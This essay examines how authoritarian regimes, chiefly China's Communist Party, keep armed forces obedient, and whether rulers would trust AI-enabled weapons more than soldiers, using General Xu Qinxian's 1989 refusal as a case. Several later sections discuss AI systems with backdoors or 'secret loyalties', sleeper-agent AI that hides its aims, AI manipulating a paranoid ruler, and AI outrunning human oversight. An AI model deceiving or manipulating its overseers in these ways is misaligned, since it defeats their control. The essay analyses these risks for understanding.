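# How authoritarian militaries think about controlling AI-enabled forces: the Chinese case and its comparisons

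## How does the Chinese Communist Party keep its army obedient?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the army of the Chinese Communist Party. Its soldiers swear to follow the Party's leadership, and the body that commands them, the Central Military Commission (CMC), is a Party organ chaired by Xi Jinping. Like other large armed forces, the PLA is acquiring weapons that can find and attack targets with little human help, and software that advises commanders. Democracies mostly debate the legality of such systems and the risk of accidents and civilian deaths. A regime that holds power through its army shares those worries and has an older one, whether its armed forces will obey. Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders have had to think about this too, but the Chinese have written the most about it. This section describes how the Party controls its soldiers, because Chinese ideas about controlling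 machines grew out of that system.

### The guardianship dilemma

A dictator needs an army strong enough to defeat mass movements from outside the regime, but that army can also overthrow him from within (Paine 2022, *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*). Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

Rulers protect themselves through coup-proofing, meaning any measure that makes a coup harder to organise. They promote loyalists, split commands so that no general controls too many troops near the capital, move officers before they gain a following, and build rival security forces to watch the army. These measures usually make the army less competent. An officer promoted for loyalty may not know how to run a division, and units forbidden to talk to one another in peacetime fight badly together in war. Saddam Hussein's army performed poorly in the early years of the war with Iran,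 and better after 1986, when he let his commanders train and plan more freely.

On the older view, rulers accept a less competent army until a serious outside threat appears, and then switch to competence. Paine thinks this overlooks that soldiers can also be disloyal without staging a coup, by standing aside while a crowd or a rebel movement brings the ruler down. A competent army can often expect to survive the change of regime intact, so it has less reason to save him. Paine therefore argues that a ruler can safely choose competence only when the outsiders are so radical that they would destroy the whole elite, including the officers.

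*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues instead that strong external threats tend to keep an army loyal to its ruler. The risk comes when the ruler and officers disagree about how serious the threat is, because the officers may then have less reason to stay loyal than the ruler thinks. Both arguments are useful for understanding China, where the best-known case of military disobedience since Mao involved no attempt to seize power.

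### The Party commands the gun

The Chinese answer to the dilemma dates from December 1929, when Party delegates from the Fourth Red Army met at Gutian, a village in Fujian province. The army was young, and many of its men were peasants or came from defeated Nationalist units. Mao Zedong's resolution for the meeting attacked what he called the purely military viewpoint, the belief that soldiers should only fight and leave politics to others. He wrote that the Red Army existed to carry out the political tasks of the revolution and that Party organisations inside it were to lead it.

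In 1935 Zhang Guotao, who had more troops than Mao, broke with the Party leadership and set up a rival one. In 1938 Mao summed up the principle of Party control over the army. He told the Central Committee that political power grows out of the barrel of a gun, and that the Party commands the gun and "the gun must never be allowed to command the Party." People outside China still quote the first part but tend to leave out the rest.

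The official name for this rule is now "the Party's absolute leadership over the military". At the top, the Party exercises it through its Central Military Commission. The 1982 state constitution created a second commission under the state, but it has the same members, and the Party's commission holds the real power. Under the Chairman Responsibility System, the chairman personally has final authority over the armed forces, and a majority of the other members cannot overrule him. The Party wrote this system into its own constitution in 2017.

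Below the CMC, authority is collective, at least formally. A US Army paper, *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), describes the arrangement. Each group army and brigade has a Party committee that makes the unit's major decisions. A political commissar, the Party's officer in the unit, has the same authority as the commander. Battalions and companies have a political instructor in the same role, and even a platoon has a small Party group. The commissar is a uniformed soldier, usually with some experience of leading a platoon or company. He runs what the PLA calls political work: ideological teaching, personnel files, discipline, Party meetings and much of what other armies leave to chaplains and welfare officers. The Party borrowed the model from the Soviet Red Army.

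### How an order passes through a unit with two leaders

Suppose a brigade receives an order to move. On the procedure that the US Army paper describes, this is what should happen:

1. The order reaches the brigade. The commander answers to the commander above him, while the commissar answers to the commissar above him, so each man has his own line to higher headquarters.
2. The staff works out a plan.
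3. The brigade's Party committee reviews it. The commissar sits as the committee's secretary and the commander as deputy secretary. Major decisions go to a vote, and both men must accept the result.
4. The commissar approves the plan on the Party's behalf.
5. The commander gives final approval and directs the operation. The commissar handles morale, discipline and propaganda, and reports upward on the commander's loyalty.

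In an emergency, either the commander or the commissar may decide alone but must answer to the party committee afterwards. The commander recommends officers for promotion, and the commissar and committee approve them.

An American brigade commander can decide without a vote, and the paper concludes that the Chinese system can slow decisions in a fast battle. It mentions that the PLA is looking at AI to speed them up. The conclusion about speed calls for some caution because the paper aims to find weaknesses that the US Army could exploit, and it relies largely on Chinese regulations and handbooks from 1995 to 2004. A commander and a commissar who get on well can presumably settle most things in a few minutes.

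The Party's gain from accepting this delay is easier to see. A commander who wants to defy an order has to win over or get around a colleague of equal standing, who can telephone his own superior. One commander tested this arrangement in May 1989.

### General Xu Qinxian says no

Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite formation based about 90 miles from Beijing, and refused to lead it against the Tiananmen protesters. For decades the story circulated in rumours and fragments, until six hours of footage from his secret court-martial appeared online in November 2025. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) dates the filming to 17 March 1990. The historian Wu Renhua, who got the video from a source he trusts, checked its details and judged it authentic. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) reports that two other historians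 of the protests saw no reason to doubt it.

The fullest text is China Digital Times' *1989年徐勤先违抗戒严命令案庭审实录* (2025), a Chinese transcript. Its editors used AI models to help produce it and warn of errors where the sound is poor. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives a condensed English version. Most of the evidence is testimony that military prosecutors collected for a political trial. Xu disputed parts of it in court, but he and the witnesses largely agree on the sequence of events.

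Little in Xu's record suggested that he was a dissident. He had enlisted in 1950, joined the Party in 1956 and taken command of the 38th in December 1987. He had already led unarmed troops into Beijing three times that spring, on 22 April, 27 April and 4 May. Crowds blocked their trucks and shopkeepers refused to sell them food, but there was no bloodshed.

On 17 May Deng Xiaoping, who chaired the CMC, decided on martial law at a meeting in his home. The Party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, accepted the decision but would not enforce it. The next day Yang Shangkun, a CMC vice chairman, passed the order to senior commanders, and at half past twelve the Beijing Military Region telephoned the 38th to summon its commander, Xu, who was in a Beijing hospital with kidney stones. His staff offered to send the commissar, Wang Fuyi, instead, but headquarters insisted on Xu.

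At about four o'clock Xu met the region's leaders. Liu Zhenhua, the region's commissar, passed on the order, and Li Laizhu, a deputy commander, gave the details. The 38th was to supply 15,000 of some 50,000 troops, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, small arms and ammunition. According to Xu's handwritten notes, which the court read out, the units were to leave behind new recruits and anyone likely to cause trouble, and were not to tell the soldiers how long the job might last.

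Xu first asked practical questions, such as what "other weapons" meant, and then said that he disagreed. He argued that this was a political matter involving the masses, and that the leadership should settle it by political means. If it had to use force, he said, the police and the garrison would be enough, and any field armies should wait outside the city as a deterrent. Good and bad people were mixed together in the streets, and he asked whom he was supposed to shoot. He said that a man who did this well might be a hero, but one who did it badly would be a sinner in history. He suggested that the Politburo, the State Council and the CMC discuss it properly, and that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, might do so too. He added that his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him.

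When they told him that the order ought to go through the army's commander, he replied with the Party's own doctrine that the army was under the Party's absolute leadership and did not obey any single person. It therefore made no difference, he said, who passed the order on. Dai Jingsheng, an officer who was present, remembered that the room then went silent for tens of seconds.

How far Xu went is still disputed. Several of the generals testified that he called it improper to issue such an order in the Party's name instead of the state's. Xu flatly denied saying this. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, a historian's study of the footage, thinks that Xu did bring up the legislature but probably never questioned the Party's command of the army, which would have been strange for a man of his background. In another account, Xu refused because the order lacked Zhao's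 signature. Liu and the region's chief of staff, Zou Yuqi, recalled him asking for a written or formal order, but neither mentioned signatures. Xu told the court that he had wanted something in writing only in case of later mistakes.

Under pressure, Xu agreed to relay the order. He telephoned Wang, his commissar, from a room near the operations centre, passed on what he had written down, and said that he did not want to take part. Wang remembered Xu saying, more bluntly, that he could not command and that the others should decide who would. After supper Xu rang Liu, asked him not to come looking for him about this again, and went back to hospital.

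The 38th's other leaders took over almost at once. Wang had received a preliminary order directly from the region's operations chief before Xu rang. Zou had the operations chief phone the 38th again to check that Xu had passed on everything, and Liu rang as well. Wang convened the standing committee of the army's Party committee, read out the order and told them about Xu, which made them furious with Xu. Wang rang Xu repeatedly that evening without getting a firm answer, and the meetings ran until after half past one in the morning. Wang and two colleagues then agreed to send the deputy commissar, Wu Yunzhong, to the hospital to persuade Xu to change his mind.

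By the afternoon of 19 May, Wu had persuaded Xu to join the army's command post in Beijing. Xu also advised telling the troops that they were going to keep order and not to suppress students, keeping ammunition out of individual soldiers' hands, and avoiding traffic accidents. But Yang had already decided the night before to strip Xu of his command, and Liu had telephoned Wang that morning with instructions to cut off contact. When Wu finally got through to Xu on 20 May to tell him so, Xu answered that he understood.

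The army moved without him, and according to one of its deputy commanders, its forward command post reached Beijing three hours early. Civilians stopped most of the troops from getting in. Wire reports in the Los Angeles Times' *China Declares Partial Martial Law After Protesters Turn Away Troops* (1989) described students lying down in front of vehicles as they left Baoding and thousands of people forming human barricades around the capital. Two weeks later the 38th tried again under a new commander. The New York Times recounts that it became notorious for the advance of 3 and 4 June, when its soldiers shot bystanders as well as people who resisted.

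Xu formally lost his post on 23 May 1989. The court reportedly sentenced him to five years in prison. He told a Hong Kong newspaper in 2011 that he had no regrets, and he died in 2021.

### What failed in 1989, and what held

Vetting failed because Xu had spent more than three decades in the Party, and the political officers who kept his file and approved his promotions had no reason to expect his refusal. Persuasion also failed at first. The region's senior commissar criticised him to his face in the meeting room, and Xu still agreed only to make a telephone call. His own colleagues persuaded him a day later by appealing to the good of the army, but by then his superiors no longer wanted him.

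The attempt to keep the refusal secret failed within hours. According to the prosecutors' list of foreign coverage, an American news agency reported at eleven that evening that a general of the 38th had refused. Seven other armies then received anonymous telegrams claiming that the 38th would not suppress the protests. Wang was so worried about leaks and morale that he blacked out Xu's words in the record of their call before filing it.

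The Party's rules also gave Xu some grounds to refuse. Torigian points to a 1980 Party document that Xu relied on at his trial. It required members to carry out decisions they disagreed with, except in urgent cases where doing so would immediately have serious consequences. Xu thought this was such a case, and what happened lends his view some support. The charge itself was also a poor fit. In the version that Human Rights in China published, Xu objected that the prosecutors had applied a wartime offence by analogy, though policing a crowd was nothing like fighting a war.

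Duplication kept the army under control. The order reached the unit by more than one route, and the commissar could act on it without the commander, in the Party committee's name. Xu's superiors could therefore isolate him and make an example of him without halting the operation. Because of his refusal, the region sent its chief of staff to watch over the 38th, which he said he would not otherwise have done, but the army still marched.

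But this was a fairly gentle test, because Xu never told his divisions to stay in barracks. He asked Wang and the committee to get on with the order, and he insisted in court that the unit should obey even if he would not. Had the commissar shared his doubts, or had Xu tried to hold the troops back, the second line of command might have been less effective. One detail in the transcript hints that soldiers could be loyal to a man as well as to the Party. When strangers came to collect Xu's belongings from the hospital, his guard lied about who owned the general's briefcase and kept it locked in a wooden chest until October, because he felt he answered to Xu.

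These theories fit Xu's case fairly well. His disloyalty, if it can be called that, was the less familiar kind in Paine's theory, because he declined to defend the regime against a crowd. It came from a disagreement about the threat, as McMahon and Slantchev would expect. Xu told the court that the protests had seemed almost over by 11 May. He did not know how badly the leaders had split, and said he could not see why they had stopped trying to persuade the students.

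Soon after Xi came to power, he blamed the Soviet collapse partly on the "nationalisation" of the Soviet army, by which he meant that the Communist Party had lost control of it. In an internal speech that Torigian quotes, he told officers of the Beijing Military Region that in 1989 "not a single soldier was swayed by the enemy". Some of them probably knew this was untrue, because Xu's old command belonged to that region. Torigian believes Xi's greatest fear is that the army will hesitate in an emergency. Xi has since kept up the pressure on his generals, including through the purges of 2023 to 2026.

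### Machines, loyalty and control

PLA writers divide modern war into stages. Mechanized warfare relies on engines and armour, and informatized warfare on sensors, networks and precision weapons. In intelligentized warfare, AI and autonomous systems are central. These systems range from decision-support software, which sorts information and proposes options to a commander, to groups of drones that coordinate among themselves. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized warfare as still on the horizon.

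Debates about such systems usually concern where the human stands relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. If a drone's camera finds a vehicle, for example, nothing happens until the operator consents. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles and a sailor can switch it off. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running, as with a munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects. The labels describe the formal arrangement, not how much thinking anyone does. An operator who has four seconds to approve a target, and only the machine's identification to go on, is in the loop but exercises little judgment.

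Loyalty and controllability are also easy to confuse. Loyalty is a person's disposition to keep obeying a particular ruler even when they could disobey and might gain from it. A system is controllable if its authorised controller can direct, predict, stop and correct it. A ruler would like his forces to be both loyal and controllable, but they can be one without the other.

Loyal officers can still make mistakes that a ruler cannot always predict or correct in time. In September 1983, Soviet air-defence officers mistook a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory for an American spy plane and shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. Moscow had no reason to doubt the officers' loyalty, but that loyalty did not prevent a disaster the leadership then had to explain to the world.

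The opposite happened in Turkey during the attempted coup of July 2016, when rebel pilots took F-16 fighters from a base near Ankara and bombed the parliament building. The government's problem was that the jets responded to whoever was flying them. They lacked what might be called "machine loyalty", which means that a system reliably serves one controller, not that it feels anything. Machine loyalty would be hard to build, because the aircraft would have needed a way to distinguish rebels from authorised pilots, and the rebels had been authorised pilots until that evening.

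## Why might an autocrat trust machines more than soldiers, or less?

Weapons that only the government could control would have kept the Turkish rebels out of the air, and several Western writers expect dictators to want such weapons. Others think a dictator who understood AI would be afraid of it. Both groups are making predictions from outside these regimes, based on what dictators usually fear and what AI can do or might do soon. They offer very little evidence of what any particular ruler thinks.

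### People as the weak link

In December 2015 Robert Work, then the second most senior civilian at the Pentagon, gave a talk at a Washington think tank about how the United States could keep its military lead over Russia and China. He wanted to fund AI that would help commanders decide faster and let soldiers work alongside drones. He also hypothesized that authoritarian regimes, because they believe people are the weak link and cannot be trusted, "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, 2015).

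The argument has two premises: that authoritarian leaders distrust their own people, soldiers included, and that full automation removes those people from combat. If both hold, such leaders should choose full automation whenever they can get it.

Work's evidence was the Soviet "reconnaissance strike complex", a plan to link sensors to precision weapons so that the army could hit targets soon after finding them. He said the Soviets had meant to automate it completely. Earlier in the talk, he had quoted Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, who thought that a fully robotic unit able to fight on its own might soon exist.

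This is weak evidence, because a general who wants robots may distrust his men, but he may also want speed or fewer casualties among them. Work himself gave reasons like these. He praised Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where incoming rockets will land and ignores those heading for empty ground, and he said that no human operator could keep up with a determined cyberattack. Russia's use of automatic air defence is no better evidence that it distrusts its soldiers than Israel's is.

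Work was also trying to persuade his audience that young Americans raised in a democracy would beat young people raised under authoritarian rule. He then acknowledged that competition might push authoritarian armies to give their own people more initiative. He would welcome that change, but it is the opposite of what his hypothesis predicts.

Machines also make mistakes. Defense One's *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots*, a report on the talk, contrasts Work's idea with the doubts of Gill Pratt, who had worked on robots for the Pentagon's research agency. Pratt believed that for some years to come people would be better than machines at deciding whether to fire, and that the danger of a machine making a bad situation much worse outweighed the benefit. An autocrat has to worry about this too, but he may accept more accidents than a democracy would if he thinks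 his officers could remove him.

Work gave a different reason at a 2016 event described in the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. He said that weapons that act independently might attract authoritarian regimes because they would concentrate the ability to act in the hands of a few leaders. Even a ruler with excellent troops might want to depend on fewer people's cooperation. An order to a Chinese brigade passes through a commander, a commissar, a staff and a Party committee, but an automated brigade might receive it directly from a terminal in the capital.

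Autonomy and central control conflict to some extent. With an autonomous weapon, the leader chooses the mission and the software chooses the target. A ruler who wanted to decide everything himself would do better with remote control, where a person he trusts flies each drone. Remote control depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, so he might have to accept autonomy in a war with a strong opponent, but he would need it much less against a crowd in his own capital.

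### An army that needs no pay

Work was thinking about wars between great powers, while Heather Roff, a political scientist, wrote about repression at home in a March 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog. She started from a theory of political survival associated with Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. In that theory, the selectorate is everyone who has some say in who leads, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A dictator's coalition may consist of a few generals, security chiefs and party bosses, whom he keeps on his side with money, jobs and privileges.

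Roff's argument runs roughly like this:

1. A regime that rules by force depends on the people who use the force.
2. Those people expect something in return, and they may turn on the ruler if they don't get it.
3. Autonomous weapons could do much of their work, if linked to systems that recognise faces and follow people's movements and online activity.
4. The weapons want no pay or status, and they never stop agreeing with a policy.
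5. A ruler who owns them can therefore pay his enforcers less and fear them less. He can even use the weapons to frighten his own coalition into supporting him.

Roff answered two objections. The first is that rulers need institutions staffed by people, who want rewards. Roff accepted this but pointed out that every system of oppression so far has relied on human beings to terrorise the population, so the past may be a poor guide to a system that doesn't. This is a fair reply, though it also means that nobody has yet seen such a system work. The second objection is that people eventually rise up against constant terror. Roff thought this would depend on the regime's technology and on whether it had free resources or foreign aid to live on. She added that the success of a few such regimes would be enough to attract imitators.

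The fifth step is the weakest, because the people who build the weapons, repair them and load their software could also demand concessions. The ruler may end up with a smaller coalition that has more engineers and fewer colonels. Her argument also covers only violence, and drones that can disperse a crowd can't collect taxes or run a railway.

A reader replied to Roff with a more modest scenario that needs no great advance in AI, in which riot-control robots still require human operators. The operators would be fewer than riot police and in no physical danger, and digital records would show what each of them did. They could work in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could watch many unarmed operators. The reader also thought that robots would make it easier to avoid using lethal force, because no officer's life would be at risk, and so the regime would create fewer martyrs.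 A few hundred people at consoles would be much easier to supervise than the 15,000 men the Chinese regime wanted from the 38th Group Army in 1989.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how societies could slowly lose control to AI, argues that automating security forces would weaken two restraints that protect citizens from their government. The first is that a government can't treat its security forces, or the people they come from, too badly, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The second is that security forces can refuse particular orders, either one person at a time or as whole organisations. A ruler worried about these restraints would presumably see weakening them as the main attraction of automation.

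### Loyal to one person

The most developed form of the argument is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It concerns "singular loyalty", meaning AI that obeys only one person or a small group. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, and must earn and keep their allegiance. If AI could replace them all, and if its developers could make it obey one man, he could seize or hold power without human supporters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about a dictator who builds police and military forces out of drones and robots and uses them to crush uprisings.

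The argument depends on machines that don't yet exist. Forethought has in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks like weapons design and military planning, and that controls robots good enough to replace soldiers completely. It says such AI is far beyond the systems of early 2025.

Forethought also expects pressure to make military AI follow the law as well as orders, and doesn't claim that AI will be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. It worries that a head of state will overcome that pressure by invoking his authority as commander-in-chief or citing a crisis. This worry fits democracies best, since an autocrat can write the law and so faces less legal resistance. China's rules already give the chairman of the Central Military Commission final authority, so an engineer who made a system obey the chairman above everyone else would be following the rules.

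Even so, "obey the leader" is a hard instruction to program, because it can be unclear who the leader is. Forethought asks what a machine should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, and such disagreements arise in dictatorships too. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and announced that he was ill, and his vice president began signing decrees as acting president. Soldiers in Moscow had to work out for themselves who was in charge. A machine programmed to obey the president would have needed a way to tell who the real president was. If it had been programmed to obey Gorbachev personally, the plotters would have had a strong reason to force him to give up his codes.

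A machine that obeys only one man also creates a succession problem. His successor can't take control of it unless someone has the power to change whom it obeys, and that person is a danger to the ruler while he is alive. The ruler's own party might object too, because an army that obeys only him can be used against the party.

### What can a dictator threaten?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI should worry dictators even more than democracies. In GZERO Media's *Why the world isn't fair*, a 2024 interview transcript, he says, like Roff, that a dictator's biggest problem is always how to control his subordinates. Dictators have historically done this through fear. Stalin, for example, could send a man to a labour camp or kill his family. Harari asks how anyone could do this to an AI that starts to go against the party line or tries to take power, when it has no family and can't be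 sent to a camp.

*AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, argues that no Roman emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution, but dozens fell to generals, governors or relatives, or became their puppets. By the same argument, a dictator who adopts AI takes on a subordinate that will be more powerful than he is.

One reply is that rulers frighten their officers because officers have interests of their own, so a machine without interests needs no frightening. Roff and Harari both start from the fact that a machine has no interests a ruler could reward or threaten. Roff thinks this makes the machine safe for the ruler, while Harari thinks it makes the machine dangerous. They disagree about whether a machine could ever work against its owner's wishes.

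Harari says AI could itself turn on an autocrat because it makes its own decisions, which makes it an agent rather than a tool. This argument is weak for many of the weapons in use today. A munition that circles over an area and dives on radars selects its own target, but it doesn't plot against the ruler. The argument is more plausible for general-purpose AI that runs long tasks with access to other computers. Forethought mentions experiments with "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real aims until they get a chance to act on them, though it judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

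Harari used to see the matter differently. In *Why technology favors tyranny* (The Atlantic, 2018), he expected that AI would probably always obey and never rebel, which is what a tyrant would want. He later told GZERO that AI had moved much faster than he expected, which may partly explain the change.

A ruler does have other means of control. He can have a machine tested, switched off or retrained, and he can copy a correction to every machine of the same type overnight, which Stalin could not do with his generals. But these controls work only if someone notices the fault in time and tells him, and officials who live in fear may prefer to keep quiet.

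Harari's other argument is that an AI adviser could gain control of an autocracy by manipulating its ruler. Autocrats tend to be paranoid, he says, and paranoid people are easy to manipulate. When one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the state, as eunuchs and counsellors did in imperial China. Harari has said elsewhere that this kind of takeover is far more likely than a robot rebellion, that it would be easier in an authoritarian regime, and that the only thing missing is leaders who trust the algorithm enough. The argument applies more to decision-support systems than to weapons. It would also apply to a system that merely makes mistakes, because a bad recommendation does more damage when nobody can overrule the leader who accepts it.

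Harari was describing what dictators should fear, whereas Work was predicting what they will do. Both could be right if dictators rush into something that is bad for them. When GZERO's interviewer suggested that China regulates AI so strictly partly because it fears losing control, Harari agreed that the Chinese were "terrified", but neither gave any evidence. We also can't infer much about how a government views its missiles from how strictly it regulates chatbots.

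*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), a paper on AI and law, claims that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because such states depend on virtues like loyalty, honour and sacrifice, which a machine can only simulate. It concludes that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in human terms.

A ruler might not care what a machine feels, as long as it fires when he orders it to. He can't know what his generals feel either, and they can also fake loyalty. But he has learned how to read people. Someone who has stayed loyal through a war or a purge has given some evidence of how he will behave next time, although the Party learned nothing useful about Xu Qinxian from his thirty-odd years of loyal service.

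### Opacity, engineers and keys

Most modern AI learns from examples. To make software that recognises tanks, developers show it thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing down what a tank looks like. They adjust millions of numbers inside the software until its answers match the labels. Nobody can read the reasons for an answer from those numbers, so the developers test the software on new pictures and count the mistakes.

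Testing works fairly well when the real situation resembles the tests. But coups and uprisings are rare, and no two are alike. Both sides may wear the same uniform and drive the same vehicles, so software that can tell Chinese tanks from American ones would not help. The ruler most needs to know how his machines will behave in the situation his engineers are least able to test. Some Chinese military writers also worry about such black boxes.

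*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects that as AI takes over more military tasks, operations will become too complex and opaque for people to oversee in practice. It also asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience, since it credits human control with helping to prevent nuclear war. An autocrat might want to eliminate that disobedience, but an officer who objects also gives him information, perhaps that the order rests on a false report or that the crowd is bigger than he thinks. Without such officers, he would have to learn these things some other way.

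An autocrat who relies on machines also depends on the people who make them. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. If soldiers can try a system only at the end of development, it is too late to change the basic design, and hidden faults come to light in the field. One of its examples is a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. The battery's timekeeping became less accurate the longer it ran, and it had been running for about a hundred hours. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers the day before the corrected software arrived.

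Nobody at Dhahran intended harm, but Forethought is more concerned with people who do. It describes "secret loyalties", where a system appears to serve the state but actually serves someone else, most likely a senior figure at the company or project that built it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which says AI could give a dictator a totally loyal army, also lists ways he could lose it, including backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, and cyberattacks.

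A general who wants to overthrow the ruler has to sound out other officers one at a time, and any of them might report him. In an AI-enabled force, a disloyal engineer may need to make only one change to the software, which every unit then receives with the next update. Hiding that change would still be difficult. Forethought thinks it would have been very hard in a prominent AI system in 2025, because the work was laborious and colleagues would have noticed. It expects this to become easier as AI takes over those colleagues' work.

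A ruler could ask for an off switch. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents and killed the crews. As Defense One (2015) points out, the operators had physical access to the system and could disable it before it did any more harm. With no person on the spot, a software switch would help only if the communications link still worked and the weapon still responded to commands. A trusted aide who holds the switch can also disarm the ruler, while if only the ruler holds it, a stroke or a lost code could leave the army without anyone to control it.

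A regime that replaces soldiers with machines can still control the people behind them through threats. A Chinese officer has a career, a pension and Party membership to lose, and often a family whose prospects depend on his good standing. Engineers can be threatened with the same losses. But a commissar who sees an officer every day may notice that he has become bitter, while he has little chance of spotting one odd instruction among millions of lines of code. Roff expects that states unable to build autonomous weapons will buy them, openly or on the black market. The engineers and their families will then live in another country, where the regime will find them harder to threaten.

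### One hundred battalions

Suppose a ruler orders 100 battalions to put down an uprising, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. On average, 5 will refuse. The number will usually be within two or three of that average, and the chance that 20 or more refuse is about one in ten million.

Now suppose the ruler replaces the soldiers with machines that all run on one system, which has a 5% chance of failing. The average is still 95 working battalions, but he actually has either all 100 or, 5% of the time, none.

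So far, the soldiers look much safer only on the assumption that each battalion decides alone, and people don't behave like that. Whoever sent the anonymous telegrams about the 38th Army to other armies in 1989 presumably hoped that refusal would spread.

To allow for this, suppose that nine times out of ten the army is calm and each battalion has a 2% chance of refusing. The tenth time, rumours of refusals are spreading and the chance rises to 32%. The average is still 5%. The table compares this army with the others and adds a machine army that runs on ten separate systems, each controlling ten battalions and each with its own 5% chance of failing.

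| Type of army | Chance of losing 20 or more battalions | Chance of losing 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers who decide independently | About 1 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| Soldiers whose refusals spread | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 70,000 |
| Machines on one shared system | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Machines on ten separate systems | About 1 in 12 | About 1 in 16,000 |

Which army the ruler should prefer depends on how many battalions he needs. The shared system is now safer than the soldiers if he needs at least 81, but the soldiers are far safer if he needs only 51. If refusals spread so easily that every battalion copies the first, the soldiers become exactly as risky as the shared machine, with a one-in-twenty chance that no battalion turns up.

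The ruler's preference also depends on what he fears. Forethought points out that some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, when the plotters could stop the others from intervening. In an army of independent soldiers, the chance that no battalion refuses is only about 0.6%, so the ruler almost always has a few unhappy units. Refusing to shoot at a crowd is much less serious than joining a coup, but a nervous ruler may ignore the difference. He might therefore prefer an army that is completely reliable nineteen times out of twenty.

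Machines are riskier than soldiers in one respect. Soldiers who refuse orders usually stay in barracks, whereas a faulty or hacked weapon may keep shooting. Writing about war in general, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) warns, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that a fault in one autonomous weapon could be present in every other weapon of its type, so large numbers could fail at once and perhaps attack their own side. If a hacker or disloyal engineer caused the failure, someone else may now control the ruler's weapons.

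Separate systems reduce this danger, and Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. This is coup-proofing applied to software, and it has a similar drawback, since systems from rival suppliers may work badly together, as units do when a ruler keeps them apart. The systems may also share a chip or a piece of code, which would make them less separate than they look.

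All of these figures depend on the invented 5%. A ruler can at least make a rough guess about his soldiers from past crises. He has no such record for a new machine, and the people best placed to estimate its chance of failing are those who built it.

### What each side would expect to see

Whether rulers trust machines more or less than soldiers should affect what their armed forces write, build and buy.

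| | If rulers trust machines more | If rulers trust machines less |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Military writers give unreliable soldiers as a reason for automation and welcome taking people out of the decision to fire | Military writers insist on human approval and political supervision, and treat AI as one more thing that could escape control |
| Weapons | Systems that need no operator, with the power to launch them held in the capital | Systems with approval steps and off switches, even where these cost speed, and autonomy only for narrow tasks |
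| Purchases | Money for machines that replace troops and officers, often on one integrated network | Money for testing, home-made chips and code, several suppliers, and software that advises officers without replacing them |

Roff's argument implies that if rulers want machines mainly to avoid depending on their enforcers, robots should appear early in the police and the units that guard the leadership, not only in the forces that would fight a foreign enemy.

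Some evidence is consistent with an autocrat trusting machines either more or less than soldiers. Every rich country buys automatic missile defences, because missiles are fast. Armies that are short of recruits buy drones whatever their rulers think of the troops. A government may promise human control to look responsible abroad. A ruler could trust machines more than he trusts his colonels and still insist that a person approve every strike, as long as he chooses that person.

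A regime's choices are more informative when they require it to give something up. An army that accepts a slower weapon to keep a person in charge of it probably means what it says about human control. Automation is most suspicious in jobs where speed hardly matters, such as guarding a palace or holding back a crowd. A ruler has less reason to replace soldiers in those jobs unless they are expensive or he doesn't trust them.

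## Who do Chinese military writers say should decide when AI advises?

Chinese officers and military academics have written extensively about AI since 2017, and most of them say that a human commander should make the final decision. A minority expects war to become too fast for a human to do so. Both groups write for official newspapers, often the same one, so their articles require some care to interpret.

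### What an official newspaper can tell us

The most important of these newspapers is PLA Daily, which belongs to the Central Military Commission. Lim (2026) points out in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that nothing appears in it without institutional authorisation. If its editors print the same view year after year, the army's leadership is presumably content for officers to read and repeat it. Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, treats this repetition as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to, but not of its sincerity.

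A single article is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one person wrote something and an editor found it acceptable. The writer may believe it, or may want a promotion or more money for his institute. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a report for an American think tank, suggests that the branches of the PLA may use the leadership's interest in AI to compete for resources. Other articles are teaching material. *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024), for example, was part of a series in the newspaper People's Navy meant to help naval personnel understand intelligentized warfare and Xi's call for unmanned combat forces. Such an article shows what the navy wants its sailors to learn, but not what its admirals say to one another.

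Neither kind of evidence reveals private belief. A colonel can hardly publish the view that software would command better than his general, or that Xi's plans for AI are foolish. When an argument never appears in PLA Daily, Lim infers only that the army doesn't allow itself to make it in print, though its officers may have thought of it long ago.

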